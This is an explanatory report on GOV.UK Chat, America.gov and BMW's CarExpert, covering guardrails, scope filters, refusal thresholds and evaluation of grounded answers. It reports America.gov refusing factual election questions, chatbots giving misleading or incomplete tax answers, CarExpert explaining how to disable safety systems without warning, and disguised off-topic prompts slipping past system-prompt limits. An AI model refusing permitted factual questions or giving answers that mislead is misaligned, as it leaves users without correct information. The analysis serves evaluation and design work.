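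**Checks on the draft.** Another model call compares the draft with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any that it breaks. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the rules cover personal information, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal, among other things. The team added this check in 2024, after testers produced bad answers that the team didn't think better prompts could prevent. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the team considered a separate call for each rule, which would make it easier to see what went wrong, but chose a single call for all of them because it was faster and cheaper and had tested well. The team also planned to watch for false positives, where the check blocks a good answer.

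This last check mostly looks for forbidden kinds of content. A polite but false statement about winter fuel payments could pass it, because finding unsupported claims takes a different check.

### How GDS graded the answers

GDS judged each change to the system against six criteria:

- groundedness
- relevance and answer rate, which includes handling out-of-scope questions properly
- factual accuracy
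- factual completeness, meaning that no necessary detail is missing
- reliability, meaning consistent answers
- reputational safety, meaning a low risk of inappropriate content.

A change had to improve at least one of these without making any of the others worse.

Most of the routine testing is automatic. The team keeps sets of questions with ideal answers, and an LLM judge compares Chat's replies with them. Two of its measures are factual precision and factual recall. As these terms are usually used, precision is the share of the reply's facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the ideal answer's facts that the reply includes. If the ideal answer has six facts and the reply gives three of them and no others, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. The team also uses GDS's *govuk-chat-evaluation* to test parts such as the router separately, so it can tell whether a bad answer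 began with a misclassified question. Experts grade samples of answers by hand, and automatic monitoring flags suspect live answers for people to review.

Automatic scores can look better than they should. A developer on the project, chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, describes a score for how well an answer matches its sources. A model extracts the claims from the answer and labels each one "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know), depending on whether the sources agree with it. The score is

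1 − (claims marked "no") / (all claims).

If the sources never mention an invented claim, the judge marks it "idk", which doesn't lower the answer's "faithfulness" score. An answer with ten claims, six supported by the sources and four not mentioned in them, scores a perfect 1.0, although only 60% of it is grounded by the usual definition. One test answer about passports also scored 1.0, even though a bug had kept every source from reaching the judge. A high score therefore doesn't rule out fabrication, though faithfulness is only one of the team's measures.

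### What the two pilots found

GDS then tested Chat with the public twice. GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the first pilot, which ran on the web for people who use GOV.UK to run a business. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that 30 business pages linked to it. The second pilot ran inside the app, and GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results of both.

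| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Language model | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

Accuracy rose from 76% at GDS's "earliest benchmark" to 90% in its latest figures. Assessors called an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and GDS says that the inaccurate ones often dealt with some parts of a question and missed others. The 10% of answers rated inaccurate therefore include omissions as well as inventions, and the omissions may well be the larger group.

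GDS attributes the gain to its data scientists and to better models, but its figures don't show how much each contributed. Between the prototype and the app pilot, the language model changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then to Claude, while the team rebuilt the search, the router and the prompts. The users also changed, from business owners to a small group testing the app. To separate these causes, GDS would have to put the same questions to the old and new pipelines, each with both the old and the new model.

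The answer rate for in-scope questions reached 88%. The 90% accuracy figure is almost certainly a share of the answers given, because a share of all in-scope questions could not be higher than the answer rate unless GDS had counted some refusals as accurate. If so, out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79), 9 got an answer that fell short and 12 got no answer.

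That estimate assumes that both figures describe similar questions and that GDS counted partial answers as answers in both. If they come from the 1,338 reviewed questions, random sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. GDS says performance after the release matched the pilot. At the same rates, the first 15,000 questions would have produced roughly 1,300 inaccurate answers, or fewer if many were out of scope.

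User surveys are a much weaker guide to accuracy. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied, but GDS analysed only 45 responses. The figures for the 2023 prototype, based on 157 responses, were nearly 70% and just under 65%. Satisfaction hardly changed even though the system improved a great deal, perhaps because people who ask a question usually can't tell what the answer has left out.

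GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and people were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. Chat could show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but GDS would first have to redesign its guardrails, because they check the full draft before anyone sees it.

### Official sources and misleading answers

*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), reports that GOV.UK Chat gave a partly correct answer to LITRG's question about repaying the winter fuel payment. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is true if the pension in the question is the person's only income. But the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so the same pensioner would have to repay if they had another £3,000 of taxable income. The reply went on to suggest checking the threshold and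 linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worries that people will stop after the first line.

This answer could easily pass a groundedness check. Under the guidance, people below £35,000 keep the payment, and the user gave a figure of £33,000. The router might not flag the question either, because it isn't vague. It leaves out a fact about the user, but nothing in the wording shows this. Chat could have asked whether the pension was the only income, or put the condition first: "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less."

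Chat gave a worse answer when LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. It said no tax would be due, but the tax rules generally treat a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner bought the house for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000, they have a gain of £100,000 and may owe tax on it, even though they received no money.

This answer could have come from official pages in at least two ways. The search may have missed the market-value rule, and the model may have concluded that there was no tax because the other passages didn't mention any. Leung and colleagues' pipeline made the same kind of mistake when it reported that a firm had raised no money. Or the model may have wrongly applied the exemption for gifts between spouses to a gift to a sister. Only GDS's logs could show which of these happened, if either did.

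Chat did well on another of LITRG's questions, about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest has to file a tax return. It gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income, said that other factors might still require a return, and explained how the tax is collected without one.

Other testers also found omissions. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that some of Chat's tax answers were misleading. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026), an advisory firm's essay, describes a question from The Times's report about someone on £99,000 whose income rises by £1,000. Chat said the person would still qualify for tax-free childcare because no upper limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when expected income, after certain adjustments, goes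 over £100,000. Chat's conclusion may have been correct, but it didn't mention the limit, and another £1 of income would have made the person ineligible.

The consumer organisation Which? asked Chat about tax on rental income. Chat explained the £1,000 allowance but not that landlords must choose between it and deducting their actual expenses. It also left out Making Tax Digital, new reporting rules that had just begun to apply to landlords earning over £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, Chat described them in detail, including the thresholds and dates.

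So the knowledge base contained the material, but Chat left it out of its answer to a broader question. None of the steps described above is designed to catch such omissions. The citations show only which pages the model used, and the check on the draft examines only the text it contains. Factual recall does measure what is missing, but only by comparison with an ideal answer, which exists for test questions and not for live ones.

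Shorter answers may make omissions more likely. In the Open Data Institute's tests of general chatbots on questions about government services, answers became less factually accurate when researchers made them more concise. Those chatbots could draw on sources other than GOV.UK, so the effect on Chat could be smaller.

### How far the outside tests count against the 90%

LITRG found that accuracy on tax was below 90%, and said that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Its published examples aren't enough to calculate an error rate. They are compatible with GDS's 90% figure, which is an average across all topics. In a hypothetical case where a fifth of questions were about tax and Chat got 70% of those right, it would average 90% overall by getting 95% of the rest right. Tax is among the topics people ask Chat about most, and mistakes there can be expensive, so accuracy by topic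 would be more useful than the average.

Which? also asked Chat several times how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, and Chat refused, either by saying that it couldn't give advice or by blocking its own draft answer. GDS deliberately keeps Chat from giving advice. If GDS classes such questions as out of scope, these refusals don't lower the 88% answer rate, even when they are unhelpful to the person asking.

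Ian Murray, then the minister responsible for digital government, defended Chat before its official launch. According to Bearing & Course Advisory, he told The Times that it had come through extremely tough testing and gave far more accurate answers than people do. GDS reports that Chat beats widely used consumer AI assistants on government questions, but none of the research methods it lists for the pilots compared Chat with helpline staff. A person on a helpline can also ask about other income before answering. GDS says it is working on a way to hand users over to departments' support staff.

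*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, a GDS post from August 2026, says the design should make clear the "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". "Small" understates a rate of one answer in ten, even if many of those answers are partly right. The app warns new users that AI can make mistakes and gives source links with every answer. But the launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised businesses "instant, reliable answers". GDS had found in 2023 that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

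The warnings also affect who pays for a mistake. Someone who acts on a wrong answer from Chat still owes the tax and may face a penalty. Which? explains that HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Because the app repeatedly displays warnings to check the guidance, Which? thinks this defence is unlikely to work. A taxpayer misled by Chat will therefore probably bear the loss, unlike Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada had to compensate even though its chatbot linked to the correct page.

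## America.gov: deciding which questions an assistant will answer

GOV.UK Chat declines to give advice because its operator decided it shouldn't. The US government's assistant, America.gov, had trouble with a similar limit on the day it opened, when it began refusing questions it had just answered from official sources.

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The assistant uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok as its language models and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites. Until 2027, it only answers questions and links to its sources. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, says it can help with benefits, forms, fees, deadlines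 and eligibility.

### Two days of answers and refusals

Reporters began asking the site political questions almost at once. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), an Associated Press report, records replies that contradicted President Trump on election fraud, a third term and the causes of climate change. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began declining to answer "political questions". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Trump, tracks the site's responses to a question about grocery prices through the same day. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), describe the next day's changes.

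| When | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Sept, morning | Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | Answered: no, with official price data | Legum |
| 29 Sept, during the launch event | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and convictions | Refused | Weissert |
| 29 Sept, afternoon | Grocery prices again | Refused | Legum |
| 29 Sept, evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
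| 30 Sept, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020, the Capitol attack, Obama's birthplace | Refused | Lotz |
| 30 Sept | Who won in 2020, asked by a colleague in Arkansas | Answered: Biden | Lotz |
| 30 Sept | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 Sept | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | Answered: no | The Straits Times |
| 30 Sept, late afternoon | The three questions from 9:15 am | Answered | Lotz |

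The assistant stopped answering some political questions, but only for some people and some of the time. This evidence comes from a few reporters' trials over two days, which don't give a refusal rate or show how the site behaved afterwards.

Officials explained very little. The White House said that the site would "continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable information, which neither confirms nor denies a change. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's request for information about the guardrails. Fortune's headline on the AP report says the White House made the chatbot stop, but AFP wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings.

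The other explanations are guesses by people outside the project. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, told Lotz that such questions may be so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that chance decides each reply. Gemini and Grok may also differ in which questions they refuse. The site says it may cache some answers, storing a reply and reusing it for up to two hours, which could make one chance refusal look like a policy. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, accepted that chance might be the cause but said the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

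Chance is the least convincing of these explanations. At 9:15 the assistant refused the reporter's questions on three subjects, and by publication it was answering questions on all three. If each reply were an independent draw with refusal probability r, that sequence would have probability r³(1 − r)³, which is at most 1 in 64, when r is one half. But the replies probably weren't independent. A refusal early in a conversation makes another more likely, and a switch from one model to the other could change all three replies together. Reporters are also more likely to write about odd sequences than dull ones.

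Two of the refusals look like paraphrases of a single instruction about politics. One read, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." The other included the phrase "political commentary or analysis of past elections". If there was such an instruction, somebody could have added it during the launch, or it could have been there from the start and the models applied it unevenly. Only the operator's records of changes to the system prompt and guardrails could show whether the instruction existed and when it was added.

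### Three reasons to decline

An assistant might decline a question because the subject is outside its job, because its sources don't cover it, or because the operator doesn't want it discussed. These refusals can look identical to the user, but each needs a different fix and a different explanation.

Someone who asks America.gov for a chocolate cake recipe is outside its job. It doesn't matter that some government website probably has one. A useful reply says what the assistant is for, and the operator has nothing to fix. (The site does make at least one exception. Stan notes that typing "play Minecraft" produces a bureaucratic rewrite of the poem that ends the game.)

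The knowledge base may also have no page on a topic that is within the assistant's scope, such as a new benefit. The assistant should then say that it found nothing, so the user knows to try other words or another source. The operator should count these refusals to learn which pages are missing.

The third reason is policy. A company may not want its assistant to discuss a lawsuit or compare its prices with a competitor's, even though the assistant has all the documents. There can be good reasons for this, but if the assistant says it found nothing, the user will wrongly conclude that the sources don't cover the question.

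The refusals about the 2020 election probably came from a policy about politics, or from a filter that mistook a factual question for a political one. Missing sources can't explain them, because the assistant had already answered from official pages and the National Archives publishes the electoral vote. The assistant's job doesn't explain them well either. A strict reading of "benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility" would exclude elections, but it would also exclude the history of inflation, which the assistant still answered a question about. In the refusal quoted by Lotz, the assistant even listed "official information" as part of its job. The grocery question looks like a filter mistake. Food prices are ordinary government statistics, and they probably looked political only because a president had made claims about them.

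Calling an election result "commentary" is also misleading, because it suggests that the result is a matter of opinion. The assistant could enforce the same policy by saying, "I don't answer questions about elections, but the National Archives publishes the results."

### When the official sources are the problem

A rule about sources limits an assistant less visibly than a refusal does. America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, written for CBS News, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and found both right and wrong answers. As a doctor and epidemiologist, Gounder could judge the answers against medical evidence as well as the cited pages. As with LITRG's test of GOV.UK Chat, the sample is too small to give an error rate.

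The assistant's health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one of these agencies, rewrote its autism page to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. An assistant that summarised the page faithfully would pass any groundedness check but still mislead parents.

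The operator could decline the subject or add sources from outside the government. Declining would deprive people of the many official health pages that are sound. Adding sources would break the promise on the home page, and somebody would have to choose them. The operator can't settle this by changing the retrieval method, because the fault is in the sources it has approved.

### How operators enforce scope

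The simplest method is an instruction in the system prompt, such as "Answer only questions about federal services." It needs no extra software and can make fine distinctions, such as allowing questions about election deadlines but not predictions. However, the same model has to follow the instruction and answer the question, and because models are trained to be helpful, it may answer questions it should decline. The result can also vary from one attempt to the next, as Nesting suggests happened here.

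A trained classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that estimates the probability that each message is off-topic. It runs before the main model, so a persuasive message is less likely to get through. It needs examples to learn from, but an operator has no real messages before launch.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, worked on that shortage. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology Applied to Off-Topic Prompt Detection*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) described the problem to a language model and had it write a large set of system prompts, each paired with on-topic or off-topic user messages. They then trained classifiers on these examples to judge whether a message was relevant to its system prompt. Because the classifiers compare each message with a description of the assistant's job, they can be used for a new assistant without retraining,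 whereas a classifier trained only to recognize tax questions would be useless to a library. The classifiers also caught some attempts to break the assistant's rules, since such messages are rarely relevant to its job.

The GovTech classifiers did better than simpler methods on the team's synthetic data. Real messages are messier, and when a model generates both the valid and the off-topic examples, they may be too easy to tell apart. An operator would have to test the classifier again on its first few thousand real messages.

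A similarity threshold is one of those simpler methods. The software declines any question whose best search match scores below a cut-off. This works reasonably well when the knowledge base has no source for the answer. It can't enforce a policy, because a question the policy excludes, such as "Who won the 2020 election?", will score very high against a page of election results. It can also refuse a valid question worded differently from the official page, such as "my check never showed up" when the page uses only the phrase "non-receipt of payment".

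Finally, the system can route a message to a person, which suits questions that are probably valid but that the assistant can't resolve. This costs money and only works when somebody is there to answer. Singapore's government seems to have kept this option open for its newest assistant, which was in public beta in August 2026. According to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), GovTech and the Public Service Division said the chatbot does not replace helplines or the officers who deal with the public.

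Many systems combine these methods, and GOV.UK Chat's router, which sorts questions by intent, is close to a classifier with more than two categories.

### Choosing a threshold

A classifier and a similarity search both produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off. In a hypothetical example, suppose a benefits assistant receives 1,000 messages, 900 valid and 100 off-topic, and declines any that score below the cut-off.

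| Cut-off | Off-topic let through | Valid refused | Valid questions as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40 of 100 | 9 of 900 (1%) | 9 of 69 = 13% |
| 0.45 | 15 of 100 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 45 of 130 = 35% |
| 0.60 | 4 of 100 | 180 of 900 (20%) | 180 of 276 = 65% |

Going from 0.30 to 0.45 stops 25 more off-topic messages and refuses 36 more valid ones, or about 1.4 false refusals for each message stopped. Going from 0.45 to 0.60 stops only 11 more and refuses another 135 valid questions, or about 12 for each message stopped. That second step makes sense only if answering one off-topic message does more harm than refusing 12 valid questions, which could be true of a request for medical dosages but is hard to believe of a request for a cake recipe.

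The share of off-topic messages matters as much as the cut-off. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 messages are off-topic. The 0.45 cut-off then stops 17 of them and refuses 49 of the 980 valid questions, so about three in four refusals are false, although the filter hasn't changed. An operator who tests on an even mix of valid and off-topic questions won't see this effect.

The assistant could soften the trade-off by using two cut-offs, declining below 0.30, answering above 0.45 and asking a clarifying question in between. In the example, 61 people would get a question such as "Is this about a federal benefit?", and 36 of them would have been refused under the single cut-off of 0.45. Each clarifying question adds a turn to the conversation.

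### How well models keep to a job without a filter

Many operators use only the system prompt to keep an assistant on topic. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for a range of single-purpose assistants, each stating what the assistant should and shouldn't handle. They then used these prompts with 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and sent them valid and off-topic questions.

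Their score combines the share of valid questions that the model accepts, A, with the share of off-topic questions that it refuses, R:

score = 2AR / (A + R).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. A model that accepts 99% of valid questions and refuses 30% of off-topic ones scores about 46%, although the ordinary average is 64.5%. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

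No model did well. The best, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 80%, and the largest Qwen-3 model scored 78%. The GPT models scored between 62% and 73%, the Phi models between 48% and 70%, Gemma about 40%, and Llama-3 about 24%. Size didn't determine the ranking, since the Mistral model was roughly a tenth as large as the Qwen-3 model it beat.

The off-topic questions were either plain or disguised. A plain question to a passport assistant might be "Which planet is the largest?" A disguised version makes the same request in terms related to the assistant's job, for example by claiming that the application form requires the answer. Models refused far fewer of the disguised questions. Their refusals seem to depend partly on vocabulary, a weakness that similarity thresholds share. Ordinary users can also change the response unintentionally by rewording a question. Lotz describes a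 colleague in Florida who sometimes got different responses from America.gov after reframing a question, for instance by asking what federal sources say about the election.

*OffTopicEval* also tested two remedies that add only a sentence or two to the prompt. The first tells the model to reduce the user's message to its core request before answering, which removes the disguise, and it improved results by up to 23%. The second tells the model to refer back to its system prompt before answering, and it improved results by 41% for Llama-3.3 70B and 27% for a mid-sized Qwen-3 model. But a prompt that stresses the limits could also make a model refuse more valid questions, so an operator should count both kinds of error again after adding it.

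All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. But an operator can easily repeat the test on the model it plans to use, with a hundred of its own valid questions, a hundred obviously off-topic ones and a hundred disguised off-topic ones.

### What model developers allow

An operator works within rules set by the company that made the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the operator (which it calls the developer), then those of the user. An operator may therefore confine an assistant to billing questions, and a user can't lift the restriction by asking. The assistant may keep its instructions confidential but shouldn't lie to the user about them. It can decline a request, but it should do so openly and not pretend to comply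 while deliberately giving a weaker answer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position, comparing the operator to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow a restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. In the constitution's example, an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to predict delays, and would follow the order.

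The constitution also lists protections for users that an operator can't switch off. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. It should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

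A filter can defeat these protections by accident. Suppose someone tells a shop's returns assistant that they have taken an overdose. An off-topic classifier would block the message and send the standard refusal, so the message would never reach the model, which was trained to mention emergency services. An operator who adds a filter has to build an exception for emergencies into it.

Neither document governs America.gov, which uses models from other companies. Its refusals would still meet Anthropic's minimum standard, because the assistant told people what it wouldn't discuss.

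### Narrow scope or broad

A narrow scope is practical because an operator can test it. A team can write model answers for the few hundred questions that people commonly ask about passports, but not for every subject on 29,000 websites. A narrow assistant also gives users fewer chances to extract something embarrassing or harmful. People may take anything on an official site as the government's position, so it makes some sense to keep a government assistant out of party politics altogether.

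However, people don't sort their problems by department. Someone who has lost a job may ask about unemployment benefit, which the states administer, together with federal health cover and a late tax payment. A strictly federal assistant would decline part of that message, and the person might take that part to a general chatbot with no fixed sources. Narrow limits also cause an assistant to wrongly refuse some questions close to those limits. These mistakes will become more harmful in 2027, when America.gov is due to handle forms and applications, because they could stop someone from enrolling in Medicare.

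The political argument for refusing is also weaker when the subject is a matter of record. An assistant can stay neutral by declining to say whether a president was a good one, but if it won't say who won an election when the government publishes the result, it favours whoever disputes that result. A public assistant would do better to answer whatever an official record settles and decline to give opinions or predictions. Every answer would need an official page to support it, so staff could check the rule case by case. The rule would not protect anyone from a bad official page, and officials could still remove a page they disliked.

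A public operator could publish a list of the subjects its assistant declines, with the date of each change. A private company may have commercial reasons not to publish such a list, but a government has few. With a dated list, reporters could have quickly checked whether someone changed America.gov's rules during the president's speech.

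## BMW's in-car assistant: answers kept close to the owner's manual

Limiting which questions an assistant answers doesn't control how it words the answers. BMW tried to control both in CarExpert, a system that answers drivers' spoken questions about their car. *CarExpert* (Rony, Süß and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that keeps answers close to the owner's manual, because an invented step or a missing warning could lead someone to handle the car unsafely.

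CarExpert handles only text. One speech service transcribes the question and another reads out the answer, so a transcription error can change the question before CarExpert receives it. Of the 4,124 paragraphs in its knowledge base, 3,537 came from the owner's manual and the rest from customer-service FAQs, BMW's car configurator and press articles. The manual's paragraphs are short, with a median of 38 words.

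### Two answers to every question

A search first picks the three paragraphs closest to the question. An input filter then decides whether CarExpert should answer. The filter is a language model prompted to decline unsafe or harmful questions. It can also ask the driver for more information or offer a clarifying question that starts with "Do you mean".

If a question gets through, CarExpert prepares two answers from the same three paragraphs. The first, the extractive answer, should be one continuous stretch of text copied from one paragraph. The team tried producing it with Albert, a small language model they trained to mark the stretch that answers the question, and with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they instructed to copy. Albert can return only words that are already in the paragraph. Its choices overlapped more with the annotators' (0.60 against 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match), but the default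 version of CarExpert used GPT-3.5-turbo. Nothing forces that model to copy exactly, so even the extractive answer can contain a changed word.

GPT-3.5-turbo also writes the second answer. It receives the three paragraphs, the conversation so far and six example dialogues. The prompt limits the answer to two sentences, which the model must take from the text "as literally as possible".

Drivers also say things like "thanks" or "that's great", which need no search. CarExpert handles these with a separate small-talk prompt that contains 20 example dialogues and the instruction "Please never answer a question with a factual statement." The rule is sensible because this prompt includes no paragraphs from the manual, so any fact in the reply would have to come from the model's training.

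Finally, a component called the answer moderator compares the two answers and sends one of them to the driver.

Both answers depend on the search, which often missed the right paragraph. On a test set built from 60 dialogues, it ranked that paragraph first for 47% of questions. The paper also reports an average score of 0.515, where a question earns 1 point if the right paragraph comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third. Together, these figures imply that the right paragraph was in the top three for between 56% and 61% of questions. For the rest, an answer could follow its source word for word and still not address the question, unless another paragraph contained the same information. The search did much better on a second BMW test set, ranking the right paragraph first 70% of the time.

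### How the moderator chooses

The moderator gives each answer an extraction score, which measures how closely its wording matches the retrieved passages:

score = (1/n) × Σ [1 − dist(x, yᵢ) / max(|x|, |yᵢ|)].

Here x is the answer, yᵢ is one of the n passages, and |x| and |yᵢ| are their lengths. The edit distance, dist, measures the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The formula divides this distance by the length of the longer text, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over the passages.

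If a passage has 200 characters and an answer copies 60 of them exactly, the answer lacks 140 characters. With plain edit distance, which counts each character change as 1, it scores 1 − 140/200 = 0.3 against that passage. An exact copy of 180 characters scores 0.9. Both answers are perfectly faithful, so the score depends on length as well as fidelity. Averaging distorts the score further, because an answer copied from the one relevant passage is also compared with the two irrelevant ones.

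CarExpert uses a weighted edit distance that counts tokens (words or parts of words). Most changes carry a penalty of 1, changes to very common words carry 0.5, and deleting a "reference token" carries 2, the highest penalty. If reference tokens are the words of the passage, which the appendix leaves unclear, the weights make the length effect stronger. A ten-word answer copied from a 40-word passage leaves out 30 words, for a total penalty of up to 60, so the score could fall to 1 − 60/40 = −0.5. The appendix mentions a final rescaling but not in enough detail to reproduce it, so plain edit distance is better treated as an illustration than as CarExpert's exact calculation.

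The score also puts honest refusals at a disadvantage. One driver asked how far the car could go on a full charge. The extracted answer said that charging from 10% to 80% takes under 40 minutes, which doesn't address range, while the written answer was "I have no information about that." The refusal has 33 characters, so against a 200-character passage it can't score above 33/200, or about 0.17, under plain edit distance. The irrelevant answer has 109 characters and would score about 0.55 if the model copied it exactly. A moderator that follows this score will tend to choose irrelevant text from the manual over an admission that the manual has no answer. An operator could avoid this by treating refusals separately, for example by first checking whether the extracted text answers the question.

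Rony and colleagues compared the extraction score with a simpler moderator that picks the answer closest in meaning to the question. With the other parts unchanged, the extraction score raised the share of extracted answers from 22% to 50%. It matched the choice of human annotators 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the simpler moderator. These figures measure only the choice between two answers, both of which can be wrong.

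The final answers became slightly less similar to the ones the annotators expected, slipping from 0.687 to 0.675 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A version with a different search model reached 0.758, but only 20% of its answers were extracted. The team still chose the version at 0.675 as the default, arguing that answers tied to the documents are safer in a car. They also suspected that the similarity measure favours the simpler moderator. That may explain the small drop, but not the gap to 0.758, because that version also used the extraction score. The team seems to have accepted less similar answers in return for more copied text.

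### When copied text is the wrong answer

Copying clearly helped in some cases. When a driver asked how to stop the car creeping forward after selecting a gear, the written answer explained how to fit a cover, while the extracted answer correctly told the driver to keep a foot on the brake until ready to drive off.

The paper's examples of failures are more worrying. Someone asked, "How can I exit the car while driving on the highway?" The written answer was that the driver could do so "by pressing the button". The extracted answer was to stop immediately, park in a safe place and then get out. That is better, but stopping immediately is dangerous in fast traffic. The input filter should have caught the question. Someone else asked how to park automatically in the centre lane of a highway, and the written answer was "Yes, you can."

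Extraction can also return a true sentence that doesn't answer the question. One question was how long the car takes to charge from 10% to 100% at 22 kilowatts. The extracted answer was less than 40 minutes, and the written answer was 34 minutes. The 40-minute figure seems to come from the sentence about charging to 80% at maximum power. It is wrong here because 40 minutes at 22 kilowatts supplies under 15 kilowatt-hours, far too little to fill most of a large electric car's battery.

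A third kind of failure is a lack of caution. When a driver asked how to disable a safety feature that stops the engine from starting automatically, CarExpert explained how to switch off all the car's intelligent safety systems, which was far more than the driver had asked for, and gave no warning. Two other language models that received the same passages also gave instructions without a warning.

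These are selected examples. Rony and colleagues do not report how often CarExpert's final answers were wrong, so readers can't tell how much the constraints reduced fabrication.

The strictest constraint is to have staff write and approve every reply in advance, so that the software only chooses among them. Air Canada's chatbot may have worked this way. Such a system can't compose a new false statement, but it can still send a reply that is out of date, or a correct reply to the wrong question, as the charging example shows. It also can't combine two rules unless somebody has written a reply that does so. It therefore suits a small number of questions where a wrong word could hurt someone, such as what to do when the brake warning light comes on, but not thousands of paragraphs about every function of a car.

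### Testing the judge

BMW later looked for a way to check CarExpert's answers without having an expert read each one. In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs could judge the answers instead. They split the manual of a BMW SUV into 4,914 passages, and BMW experts wrote questions that a single passage could answer. After CarExpert answered the questions, specialists whose job is to check BMW's manuals labelled 103 answers for relevance to the question and for consistency with the retrieved passages, meaning that the answer added and distorted nothing.

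The researchers tested five language models as judges, using five prompting methods and four randomness settings. The simplest combination, GPT-4 given the passages, the answer and a direct question, was among the best. It matched 92.2% of the experts' consistency labels and 90.2% of their relevance labels, and took 4.5 seconds per answer. A "round table" of five copies of GPT-4 with access to each other's verdicts took 23.7 seconds and did no better overall, matching 90.2% of the labels for consistency and 92.2% for relevance. Each two-point difference amounts to only two of the 103 answers.

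These figures measure GPT-4's reliability as a judge, not CarExpert's accuracy. A 92% agreement rate is possible whether nearly all of CarExpert's answers were right or many were wrong and GPT-4 marked them wrong. The study doesn't report how many answers the experts rejected.

That omission also makes it hard to tell how good the judge is. If the experts accepted 93 of the 103 answers as relevant, a judge that approved everything would reach 90% agreement without catching any bad answers. An operator would need to know what share of the bad answers the judge caught and what share of the good ones it rejected. The 92.2% is probably a little high, because it is among the best results from 100 combinations tried on the same 103 answers. Even without that selection effect, the true rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 96%, given the sample size.

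The errors that the judges missed are more informative than the averages. BMW's "welcome window" is a small greeting on the car's screen. When a driver asked about it, the search returned a passage about opening the car's windows by holding down the unlock button on the key, and CarExpert described the welcome window as a feature for opening the windows with the key. In another answer, it said that the lane change warning light means a vehicle is crossing from the left and the driver must brake or swerve. According to the manual, the system detects vehicles in the blind spot or approaching from behind in the next lane, so braking hard in response could cause an accident.

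CarExpert also confused two of BMW's technical terms. It gave the manual's instruction for turning on the "standby state" as the instruction for the "idle state", which is a different state. Giebisch and colleagues suggest that models confuse the two words because they are often synonyms in ordinary English. None of the judging methods handled these examples correctly, even in its best run. A judge that learned from similar text is likely to make the same mistake as the model it is checking.

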